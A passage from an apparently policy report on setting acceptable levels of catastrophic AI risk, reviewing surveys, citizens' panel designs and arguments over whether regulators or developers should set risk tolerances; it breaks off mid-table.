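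Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to models and facilities. They would check during development whether the safeguards match the model's level. For AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, the paper proposes separate testing and disclosure rules, and civil penalties for companies that knowingly hide serious risks. It does not specify whether an examiner could stop a release or would have to ask someone else to do so.

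The scale draws on two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into categories by the harm that an uncontrolled release could cause. Health authorities assign laboratory work to four biosafety levels, each with its own equipment and procedures. Both systems apply the same rules to everyone in the same position, which is a major advantage. Under the scale, two developers with equally dangerous models could no longer choose different safeguards, and neither could gain by moving its own threshold.

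A hazard scale shows how dangerous something is and what precautions go with it, but not the probability of disaster that remains. Suppose agencies assign the invented model to level 3 and require safeguards that block 80% of the added risk, which would just meet a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. Safeguards that block 60% would leave a risk of twice that limit. The agencies would be choosing a tolerance when they chose the safeguards, as a company does when it sets a capability threshold, but their published table would show only the safeguards.

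The bodies on the paper's list have expertise in weapons, software and disease that would make the levels more accurate, but the paper gives the public no role in deciding how much risk to accept. Six months would be long enough to publish a draft scale for comment that lists the safeguards and the residual risk at each level.

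## Public consultation on acceptable AI risk

A published hazard scale would give people a specific level of safety to accept or reject. Most surveys and consultations on AI have asked other questions, such as which dangers worry people, how likely those dangers are, or whether the government should regulate AI. The answers can help a developer decide what to test for, but a person who ranks biological attacks as the worst danger hasn't said whether a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of one is too high.

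### Which risks matter and how likely they are

In a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. According to the GlobeNewswire press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends, and five more than 10% likely to do so even with reasonable, cost-effective precautions. The estimates cover the period to 2030, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers warn against adding up the percentages, because the categories overlap.

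Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. The experts' percentages are estimates and don't show what chance of catastrophe the experts would accept. The study also counts either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. A $100 billion loss is about a fifth of what Anterola and colleagues assume cybercrime costs the world each year. Someone might accept a 10% chance of that loss but refuse a far smaller chance of a million deaths.

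Other surveys also measure beliefs about likelihood. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that a quarter of Australians believe AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years. This figure doesn't measure how many Australians would accept the risk, because some who believe it exists may think it is worth taking, and some of the others may want a ban for other reasons.

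### The Collective Intelligence Project's exercise with OpenAI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public input into AI decisions, asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them in making AI safe for the public. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. Participants saw two statements at a time, chose the one they preferred, and could add their own (Collective Intelligence Project, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, and participants wrote the other 44, including the five most popular.

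The top statement was that people should fully understand AI models and not rely too much on something they don't understand. The second called for sufficient regulation, and the least popular was a call to scrap the rules and let AI "run wild". When the organisers grouped the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every specific danger. The highest-ranked danger was misuse, which included misinformation and hate speech as well as violence.

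Choosing between pairs of statements produces a ranking, which can't show how much risk anyone would accept. A participant who would accept a 1 in 100 chance of a biological attack and one who would accept only 1 in a million could vote identically on every pair. The moderators also removed statements that nobody could act on. Their example, that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", expresses a risk tolerance close to zero.

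OpenAI had agreed to consider the findings and respond to them, and it joined six of the participants for a roundtable. It hadn't agreed to change anything. The project's six recommendations ask companies to:

- monitor models after release
- test for overreliance
- show that they enforce their usage policies
- share data on how people use their models
- invest in public understanding
- create forums for public input

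OpenAI could have followed all six of these without setting or moving a capability threshold, so there is no good reason to credit the exercise with changing one. Two years later, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's safety framework 0% for consulting the public or regulators about its risk tolerance.

### The OECD, GovAI and Oxford study

A 2024 study came closer to the subject by asking how to set thresholds for advanced AI and who should set them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran it with researchers from GovAI and the University of Oxford. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports on both parts, an expert survey and a public consultation.

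#### Who answered

The researchers invited 379 experts to take the survey between mid-September and mid-October 2024, and 166 took part. Most invitees came from the OECD's network of AI experts. The rest were AI researchers outside it, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of respondents. About two thirds of respondents lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada.

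The public consultation ran on the OECD's AI website from 26 July to 1 October and drew 45 participants, at least three of whom also took the expert survey. Participants had to log in and write answers to six open questions. Eleven recommended the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues, which few people outside the field would have read. The consultation seems to have reached mainly people who already worked on the subject, although it was open to everyone.

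#### Which thresholds the experts favoured

The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They wanted several kinds of threshold with different purposes. Capability thresholds averaged 1.13, risk thresholds 1.07, and red lines, which forbid a capability regardless of safeguards, 1.01. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training averaged only 0.28, and respondents disagreed about them more than about anything else.

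The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model (1.22), but their responses averaged 0.00 on whether exceeding a threshold should automatically block the release. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of risk estimates. Respondents also worried that companies would play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

The experts supported an upper limit above which risk is unacceptable (average 1.25), a lower limit below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and a duty between the two to add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). Together, these apply the British nuclear scheme to AI. Yet support averaged only 0.02 for another statement that proposed two tiers of risk threshold, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks. Some respondents may have wanted more than two tiers, and others may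 have reacted to the wording, even though they were specialists.

The respondents gave similar, modest support to three ways of justifying a risk threshold without asking people what they would accept: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about a fourth such method, inferring a limit from the risks people take in everyday life, such as driving (−0.02).

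#### Who the experts thought should decide

| Who should set the thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Letting developers set their own thresholds was the least popular of all 98 statements, although this is mostly how thresholds are set now. Respondents wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, and this statement had the highest score in the survey (1.56).

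Respondents were less enthusiastic about input from the public, which they rated lowest (0.66), below AI companies (1.12) and top-rated academic institutions (1.43). Some thought the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That concern is fair when the task is to estimate how a model changes an attacker's chances, but people don't need to understand virology to have a view on how many expected deaths a new medicine is worth.

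Private-sector respondents differed from the rest on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, a question that matters for company frameworks. People outside the private sector tended to agree that they should (average 0.70), while the private-sector average was just below zero (−0.08). The reported private-sector averages are all multiples of one-twelfth, so they may come from as few as 12 people, and a larger survey is needed to confirm the gap.

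#### What the public consultation added

Much of the consultation concerned computing power. Twenty-six participants said that computing thresholds should only complement other kinds of threshold. Nineteen suggested thresholds based on capability, 14 on how and where people use a system, and 13 on risk. One participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Twelve participants stressed expert assessment in choosing the threshold levels, and eight stressed public consultation.

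None of the six questions was about how much risk would be acceptable. The study gives a regulator good evidence that experts distrust limits set by companies alone, and a list of qualities those experts want in a threshold, but no number to adopt. Even its support for thresholds needs some caution because, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, the survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea.

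### The claim of a 4,000-fold safety gap

A University of Queensland survey seems to offer a benchmark for acceptable AI risk. In January 2026, Noetel reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Based on expert forecasts, he estimated AI's risk to be at least 4,000 times that of flying. The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). An earlier edition, described in *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, asked which risks worried people most. The top answers included harmful misuse or accidents, cyberattacks and job losses.

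#### Redoing the division

Noetel gives three figures that could go into the calculation. The risk of dying on a flight is 1 in 30 million, aviation kills about 150 people a year, and expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. The article doesn't show how he combined them, and the ratio depends heavily on the method.

| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
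|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 with risk per flight | 2% ÷ 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Average chance of catastrophe per year with risk per flight | 2% ÷ 74 years ÷ 1 in 30 million | About 8,100 |
| Expected deaths per year from AI and from flying | 600,000 ÷ 150 | 4,000 |

The 600,000 expected deaths in the last row are calculated backwards from his answer. They fit his comparison with five Dreamliners crashing every day, since 600,000 deaths a year is about 1,640 a day, or roughly 330 per plane. He therefore probably compared expected deaths per year, which at least puts both sides in the same unit.

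However, he also needed a death toll to get 600,000 expected deaths a year from a 2% chance of catastrophe. Over the 74 years to 2100, the yearly figure adds up to about 44 million expected deaths. At a 2% chance, that implies an average toll of 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of humanity. This average could combine a small chance of extinction with a larger chance of something less severe, but the article gives no such breakdown. If the catastrophe killed 10 million people, the same 2% chance would make AI 18 times as deadly as flying. If it killed one million, the lower bound in the MIT and Queensland study, AI would be less than twice as deadly.

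#### Whether the two sides are comparable

Aviation's 150 deaths a year are recorded, whereas the AI figure is a forecast of something that has never happened, and forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of six. The AI figure also covers everything AI might do until the end of the century, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a particular model.

Expected deaths are also a poor guide to what the 94% wanted. If they accepted 150 expected deaths a year from AI as a whole, the same as from flying, the limit would allow 30 models like the invented one in the first section, which adds five. If the models' risks simply added up, the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people would rise by 1.5 percentage points, which is probably not what most people who asked for airline-grade safety meant.

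The result also depends on the choice of aviation as the comparison. Spread over eight billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is an individual risk of about 1 in 13,000, slightly below the 1 in 10,000 that Britain's nuclear regulator treats as the upper limit for a member of the public. The risk is 4,000 times too high by the aviation comparison, but under the British limit it could be tolerable if operators reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. An individual limit suits a local reactor better than a danger to everyone at once, but aviation isn't an obvious match for that kind of danger either.

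#### What level of risk Australians accepted

The 94% chose a familiar industry as a standard. Noetel doesn't give the question's wording, so it is unclear whether respondents saw the 1 in 30 million figure or had to consider the trade-offs of such safety. Most people would like any product to be as safe as a plane if that involved no trade-offs.

The survey's questions about trade-offs are more useful. Half of respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. This question comes close to measuring risk tolerance because it specifies a likelihood, a kind of harm and a benefit. The answers also undermine the 4,000-fold claim, because about half the sample either accepted a 1% risk or didn't rule it out, and that risk is 300,000 times as high as 1 in 30 million.

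Eighty percent also supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Preferring this option doesn't mean they would accept a 0.5% risk. Some may have wanted a longer delay, and a majority supported even 50 years. These answers are good evidence that many Australians would give up a lot of progress for safety, but they don't establish a maximum acceptable risk, and the survey offers no basis for treating 1 in 30 million as one.

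### Why support for regulation is not a risk tolerance

Polls in Australia and the United States consistently find that people want more control over AI. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI policy, cites figures showing that four in five Americans would keep safety rules even if they slowed development. In the same figures, 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider regulation urgent, but they agree much less on what form it should take or whom to trust with it.

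People with almost any risk tolerance can support safety rules. One might want to stop the hypothetical model, which adds 0.5 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, while another would be satisfied if its developer tested it and reported the result. Both would tell a pollster that they want rules even if progress slows. The poll question gives no length for the delay, which could be a month or ten years, and doesn't include how much safer people would be afterwards.

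The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), which comes from an Australian campaign for safe AI, the most popular choice was a balanced approach that protects people and allows innovation. When the pollsters offered only strict or minimal rules, 69% chose strict ones. Noetel reports that 74% of Australians worry more about too little regulation than too much, but those respondents also had to pick one of the two.

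Given these results, a legislator who opposes every limit on AI can't plausibly claim to speak for most voters in either country. But the results don't help a regulator choose between a risk tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 10,000.

### Proposals for citizens' panels

A citizens' assembly, or deliberative panel, brings together randomly chosen people, gives them time and evidence, and asks them for a joint recommendation. This format suits a question about risk better than a short poll because participants can ask what the numbers mean. In 2026, several people proposed such bodies for AI.

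In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast frontier AI should develop. Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. In July it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it was designing community assemblies.

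The most detailed plan comes from Frazier (2026), who proposes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three model "constitutions", the documents that tell models how to behave. Council members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000 signatures. Developers could decline to use any of the three, but they would have to give up federal contracts that require one.

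Decisions about speed and model behaviour affect catastrophic risk without setting a limit on it. If an assembly slowed development by a year, a developer could still release a model afterwards with whatever risk the developer considered acceptable. A council could choose a good constitution for a model without deciding how often the model may break it. A panel on risk tolerance would need to answer a separate question, such as "What is the largest increase in the yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 people that you would accept from releasing this model?"

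### Designing a panel on acceptable risk

Frazier's council is a good starting point because a group of 100 is large enough to include a range of views and three months gives members enough time to learn the basics. Five problems would remain, and the council would still need a voting rule.

#### Very small probabilities

Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack each year. Over 50 years, the first gives a 4.9% chance of at least one attack and the second a 0.5% chance. If each attack kills 10,000 people, the first means ten expected deaths a year and the second means one. Panel members should see the risk expressed in all these ways, since each makes a different aspect easier to grasp.

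The organisers could describe the same model several times, each time with a different level of risk, and ask each panel member whether to release it, instead of asking for a number. Half the panel would start at 1 in 100 and move down, while the other half would start at 1 in a million and move up. If the two halves' final answers differed by a factor of ten, the starting point would have influenced them, and the panel should discuss the difference and vote again. If the difference persisted, the organisers should report a range.

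The organisers could also repeat the exercise with the death toll raised from 10,000 to a million. If a member's limit stayed the same, the moderator could ask why, since the member might have a good reason or might not have taken in the size of the change.

#### Question wording and briefing

The question put to panel members has to specify the harm, the period, the benefits and, because of marginal-risk clauses, the baseline from which added risk is measured. It should also explain how to apply the limit when a risk estimate is a range. Panel members might choose a limit of 1 in 1,000 if the whole range must fall below it, but 1 in 10,000 if only the best estimate must.

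People's beliefs about the size of the danger vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains part of the gap. Selecting panel members at random would avoid that bias, but they would still disagree about the danger.

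A panel can keep such disagreements out of its answer by treating the estimate as given. If the question begins "Suppose that the model adds 0.5 in 1,000", a member who thinks the true risk is far higher can still answer it. Speakers could frighten or reassure the members, so people who want faster development and people who want a halt should agree on the briefing text or publish their disagreements in it. Frazier would have experts in government and industry compile the training materials, which is risky when the question is how much danger those same institutions may impose.

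#### Secret evidence

Panel members can choose a limit without seeing secret evidence, but they would need some reason to believe that a model meets it. The panel could appoint a reviewer with a security clearance and no ties to the developer. The reviewer would read the secret evidence and report publicly only on whether the model's estimated risk falls below the limit and how confident the reviewer is.

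The panel could also choose a stricter limit for models whose evidence no independent reviewer has seen. For instance, it might allow an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year after an independent review and 1 in 100,000 without one. This would give developers a reason to let a reviewer see their evidence.

#### Who counts as affected

An AI-assisted pandemic could kill people anywhere, but a panel of 100 Americans would represent only about 4% of the world's population. Landemore's global assembly would include people from other countries, but organizers would have to recruit and brief participants in dozens of languages, and no government would have to follow the result. Alternatively, several countries could each hold a panel on the same question, using the same briefing. Publishing each panel's results separately would show whether people in the country that approves a model tolerate more risk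 than people in the other countries that share the danger.

Some groups would also face more danger than others. Hospital patients, for example, are especially vulnerable to a cyberattack that shuts down equipment. A random sample of 100 people might include very few of them, so the organisers should invite witnesses from such groups. Giving those witnesses votes would be harder to justify, because the panel would no longer be a random sample and the organisers could change its decision by choosing whom to add.

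#### Turning the answers into one limit

The members will probably not agree, so the organisers need a voting rule. Suppose that a panel of 100 people gives these answers for an attack that kills 10,000 people:

| Highest added yearly chance a member accepts | Members | Members who accept a risk of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | 55 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 80 |
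| 1 in 1 million | 12 | 92 |
| None | 8 | Not applicable |

A simple majority would set the limit at 1 in 1,000, and the developer could release the hypothetical model. A two-thirds majority would set it at 1 in 10,000 and block the release. Under a nine-tenths rule, the limit would be 1 in a million. The voting rule can matter as much as anything the members learn in three months. The organisers should choose the rule before anyone votes, and publish the whole table so readers can see what limit another rule would have produced.

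The result of a vote by a 100-member panel is also imprecise. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about ten percentage points either way, so if one panel voted 55 to 45, another could easily have voted the other way. Putting the panel's final question to several thousand people would give a more precise result, but those people would not have spent months thinking about it.

#### A duty to respond

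OpenAI promised to respond to the Collective Intelligence Project, but no decision-maker had to respond to the OECD study. The EU consulted widely on its Code, but about a procedure rather than a level of risk. By contrast, after the Sizewell B inquiry asked for published limits, Britain's safety regulator published a text for comment and later tightened part of it.

Before the panel meets, the developer or regulator should agree in writing to reply by a fixed date, perhaps within 60 days, and to name the person responsible. It should then either adopt the panel's limit or publish a different one with reasons. The panel would still only comment, which is the third degree of involvement, but even a company that rejected its advice would have to state its own risk tolerance. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed had done so in full.

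A government could go further by buying only models that meet the limit, as Frazier proposes for constitutions. The panel would then come close to setting the limit for developers that want federal contracts. This condition would not restrain a company willing to lose the contracts, and it would work only if the government applied it even to models it badly wants for defence or intelligence.

Two-year terms would let the same members reconsider the limit when circumstances change. Testers could assess each new model against the existing limit, but the members should meet again if attacks become more frequent or the benefits turn out larger than expected. Under Frazier's plan, CAISI could reconvene the council. Members of a risk panel should also be able to call a meeting themselves, in case the government doesn't want to.

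## Arguments over who should set the tolerance

A citizens' panel can recommend a limit on catastrophic risk, but a public authority or the developer still has to adopt one. Many arguments about which of them should do so are really about who is better at estimating risk, but the better estimator isn't necessarily the one who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The case for a public authority

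The case for having a body answerable to the public set the tolerance is that the people at risk did not choose the risk, that a developer gains from a release but would bear only part of the loss, and that competition pushes tolerances up.

#### The people at risk did not choose it

The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that AI's dangers fall on users, bystanders and nearly every sector of the economy. For most risks, they placed primary responsibility on developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

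Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They draw on Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who proposed a looser limit than the American regulator's. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. His proposal is consistent with this view if experts may suggest a limit but only public officials can adopt it.

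Neither a developer nor a public authority could get consent from every person a pandemic might kill. A tolerance set by a public authority also applies to people who voted for the losing side and to children, who can't vote. The realistic choice is therefore between imperfect procedures. People can petition a regulator, challenge it in court and vote out the government that appointed it, but they have no comparable way to make a developer lower its limit before a disaster.

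Being responsible for preventing harm doesn't by itself entitle developers to set the tolerance, though they might argue that it does. A lorry driver is responsible for driving safely but doesn't set the speed limit. Developers can also object to a limit on the grounds that a general-purpose model is like electricity, whose suppliers aren't responsible for every use. Koessler and colleagues accept that a limit can't cover every consequence of a model. They think it is most justified for single events that cause large-scale harm, where the developer supplies the user directly rather than through another company.

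#### The developer pays only part of the loss

Koessler and colleagues describe catastrophic risks from AI as externalities, costs that fall on people outside the company. They conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the tolerance. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, reached a similar conclusion about Norway's offshore oil industry, where each operator must write its own criteria for acceptable risk. Using expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its probability, they argued that such criteria would not in general serve society.

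The invented model from the first section shows why. It adds 0.5 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If society values preventing a death at $10 million, the attack would cost $100 billion. The developer is worth $50 billion and can't lose more than that. Releasing the model without safeguards earns the developer an extra $30 million a year.

developer's expected loss: 0.0005 × $50 billion = $25 million a year

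society's expected loss: 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million a year

The developer gains $5 million a year on average by releasing the model without safeguards, while society as a whole loses $20 million.

This calculation leaves out the benefit to customers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British AI regulation, suggests that users may capture most of AI's economic value. If unrestricted access is worth $40 million a year to customers, on top of the developer's $30 million, the total benefit is $70 million and society gains from the release. But a developer that earned only $30 million and had to pay for the whole loss would hold the model back.

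Private incentives can therefore make a company too cautious or lead it to take too much risk. Too much risk is the greater worry when the harm is catastrophic, because a company's losses stop growing once it is bankrupt. If the attack killed a million people, society's expected loss would rise to $5 billion a year, while the developer's would stay at $25 million.

#### Competition pushes tolerances up

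Anterola and colleagues argue that a company that adopts a weaker threshold, or one that outsiders can't check, puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. They also show that thresholds already differ between companies. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High" and added safeguards, as its framework required. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that would have required it to take precautions, though it could still choose to.

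Competition could also reward safety, and companies could agree on a common standard without government involvement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests industry-led frameworks could build consensus on which risks to track and how to measure them. This consensus would make assessments easier to compare, but companies that agree on every measurement could still accept different amounts of risk. Customers provide only a partial check, because a hospital, for example, has little reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to a terrorist on another continent.

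Google DeepMind, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, acknowledges that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. A voluntary agreement could break down as soon as one member left, and no existing body can enforce a common minimum across companies.

Even careful companies can create too much risk together. If 50 models each add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack and the risks add up, the total is 1 in 200, even though every developer stayed within a strict limit. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, point out that society accepts the combined risk from all companies. Only a body with authority over all of them can limit that total. This is probably the best argument for public authority, because it doesn't depend on any developer being greedy or careless.

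#### Why companies should still use capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, but they advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to measure. The two recommendations are compatible because a regulator could set the risk threshold and each developer could derive its capability thresholds from it.

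A common limit would also help a developer allocate its safety budget. Without one, the developer might set a very strict capability threshold for biology and a loose one for cyberattacks, and not notice that it had accepted far more risk from cyberattacks. Expressing both risks in expected deaths or dollars makes the difference visible.

Under Koessler and colleagues' proposal, a company whose risk estimate exceeds the limit might have to run more tests or notify its regulator, which could have a veto, but the release would not be blocked automatically. A company with good reason to distrust the estimate could also keep a capability threshold that looks too loose. That flexibility makes sense while estimates are poor, but companies have an incentive to distrust unwelcome ones. Requiring the regulator's agreement for each exception would remove much of the problem.

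### The case for developer discretion

#### Estimates are too uncertain

A limit of 1 in 10,000 is hard to enforce if nobody can tell whether a model's added risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. This is a serious objection to a strict numerical rule, especially in biology, where Anterola and colleagues could not produce any estimate. But the objection is about assessing risk, and a developer applying its own tolerance faces the same uncertainty.

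A very uncertain estimate can still be enough to settle some decisions. Anterola and colleagues estimate that open access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. Using the lowest figure in their range for worldwide cybercrime reduces the estimate to about $14 billion, still far above their reference point of $1 billion. For restricted access, whether the harm exceeds $1 billion depends on which assumptions they choose. Most of their inputs are guesses, so even the open-access result needs checking, but the example shows how a limit could rule out one form of release and leave another to judgement.

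Caputo and colleagues suggest tiers based on harmful scenarios where risk cannot be quantified, with wider safety margins where measurement is poorer. A public authority could set these tiers as well as a company could.

Aven and Vinnem (2004), writing about offshore oil and gas, would choose safety measures by their cost-effectiveness, broadly defined, rather than set risk limits in advance. They object that a company that has met a fixed limit may see no reason to make further cheap improvements. But a cost-effectiveness test needs a value for each death prevented, and whoever picks that value influences how much risk remains. A developer could also use the test to justify releasing a very dangerous model because every safeguard is expensive, unless withholding the model is one of the options. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for highly uncertain decisions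 and for harms that have no price. Britain's ALARP duty combines a cost test with an upper limit on risk.

#### Companies hold the expertise

Caputo and colleagues accept that developers have the most technical expertise and are closest to the technology. Ritchie and colleagues also think developers are better placed to assess what their models can do than the businesses that use them. But a risk assessment also needs government intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

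Technical knowledge alone can't determine a risk tolerance. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems that requires society to set an acceptable failure rate through public deliberation before certification begins. That rate can't be inferred from the system's behaviour or supplied by its developer, and without it there is no standard for passing a test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly has developers estimate the risk of catastrophic events and regulators set acceptable levels of harm.

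Developers' expertise matters to the choice of tolerance when they know the drawbacks of a limit. For example, if a strict limit would delay a tool for vaccine research by a year, a regulator that didn't know this might choose a limit that caused more deaths than it prevented. Developers should therefore give evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of limits, but they don't need the final say to do that.

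#### Fixed levels go out of date

An official list of test scores and safeguards could be obsolete before it took effect. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic revised its policy four times in about five months.

This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but it applies much less to a limit on harm. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths means the same thing whichever model poses it. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage of risk thresholds, because companies can change their safeguards without waiting for a new rule.

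A tolerance can need revising after it is set. People may accept more risk if models start to cure diseases, and a limit for each model becomes too loose if the number of models grows. The authority could schedule regular reviews and hold an early one after a major change.

#### Officials may be captured or political

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they oversee. Caputo and colleagues warn that this could happen to both auditors and government authorities, and Khlaaf and Myers West describe the AI industry's lobbying power over American decision-makers. A captured official could distort the assessment by accepting weak evidence, or could choose a loose limit. The result might be much the same as letting developers decide, except that the public would wrongly believe an independent body was protecting it.

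Officials can also use their power for other purposes. The US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models in June 2026 without publishing a limit on risk, and the American AI Security Act would let an intelligence agency with its own uses for dangerous models decide whether models are released. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations use the idea of an arms race with China to push for looser limits, especially on military AI. A public authority that accepted the arms-race argument could tolerate more risk than a cautious developer would.

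These dangers are mostly reasons to limit the authority's power. A law could require it to publish its tolerance in advance, give reasons for exceptions and defend its decisions in court. Outsiders could then see when it made an exception for a favoured company. Ritchie and colleagues raise the option of keeping UK AISI as a separate source of expertise for an independent regulator, which would make it harder for one office to control both the findings and the decision. If a government refused such limits, the case for letting developers set the tolerance would be much stronger.

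### Secret evidence and unstable opinions

Some people who favour public authority still oppose wide consultation. A government can't publish instructions for a biological or cyber attack, so the public would lack some of the best evidence. People also have little experience of very rare events, and a small change in a question's wording could change their answers.

Regulators' limits also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of the limits that different authorities set on the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people. A British body accepted 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances, while a Swiss office accepted only 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The different activities may explain part of the gap, but experts clearly have no single correct number that public opinion would distort.

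Members of the public can deliberate on how many deaths are at stake, how likely they are and what benefits might justify the risk, while experts with security clearances translate their conclusions into thresholds. Dutch nuclear rules allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, so the limit becomes 100 times stricter when the number of deaths rises tenfold. A panel could decide whether it is equally averse to large disasters without knowing how a reactor works, and could apply the same reasoning to AI.

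The experts would then use secret evidence to decide which capabilities and safeguards meet the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about different stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent and releasing it. Their aim is to make it harder for a company to push the total risk estimate below a limit, but fewer people would also need to see details of every stage.

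Experts with security clearance could still change the tolerance while translating it, for example by comparing the limit with the middle of their estimated range of risk instead of the top. If the public's recommendation includes a rule for handling uncertainty, the experts can say publicly whether they followed it without revealing how an attack works.

### People in other countries

A national authority answers to its own citizens, but an AI-assisted attack could happen anywhere. Koessler and colleagues conclude that a limit for AI may need to cover harm worldwide. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if deaths from the invented attack were spread evenly, 0.2 of the five expected each year would be American. A US government that counted only American deaths would have the same incentive problem as a developer, because most of the loss would fall on outsiders.

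Other governments have limited power to correct this. Ritchie and colleagues warn that companies might leave Britain's relatively small market rather than meet requirements they don't already follow. The European Union, with a larger market, has a better chance of changing products worldwide. But a country that bans a model can still suffer an attack planned with it abroad.

Countries could more easily agree on a common maximum risk, with each free to be stricter, than on letting the strictest country set the limit for everyone, which would give each country a veto over useful models. The 27 nations that promised in Seoul to develop shared thresholds could start with a common maximum, and an agreement among the few countries that host leading developers would cover most of the risk. Until then, the government approving a model could count foreign deaths equally with its own and publish the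 total without needing a treaty.

None of this makes a developer a better representative of people abroad. Its customers don't vote on its safety framework, even if they live in a hundred countries, and people who aren't customers are also at risk.

### Three divisions of labour

Suppose the developer of the invented model estimates that it adds 5 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the attack. Government testers, who know more about potential attackers, correctly estimate 8 in 10,000. The developer's limit is 10 in 10,000, while the public authority would accept 1 in 10,000. After release, someone finds a way to halve the share of attacks that the model's safeguards prevent.

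In the table, the safeguards at first remove seven eighths of the added risk wherever the 1 in 10,000 limit applies. The weakness then cuts this to seven sixteenths.

| Who does what | Added yearly chance at release | Added yearly chance after the weakness appears |
|---|---|---|
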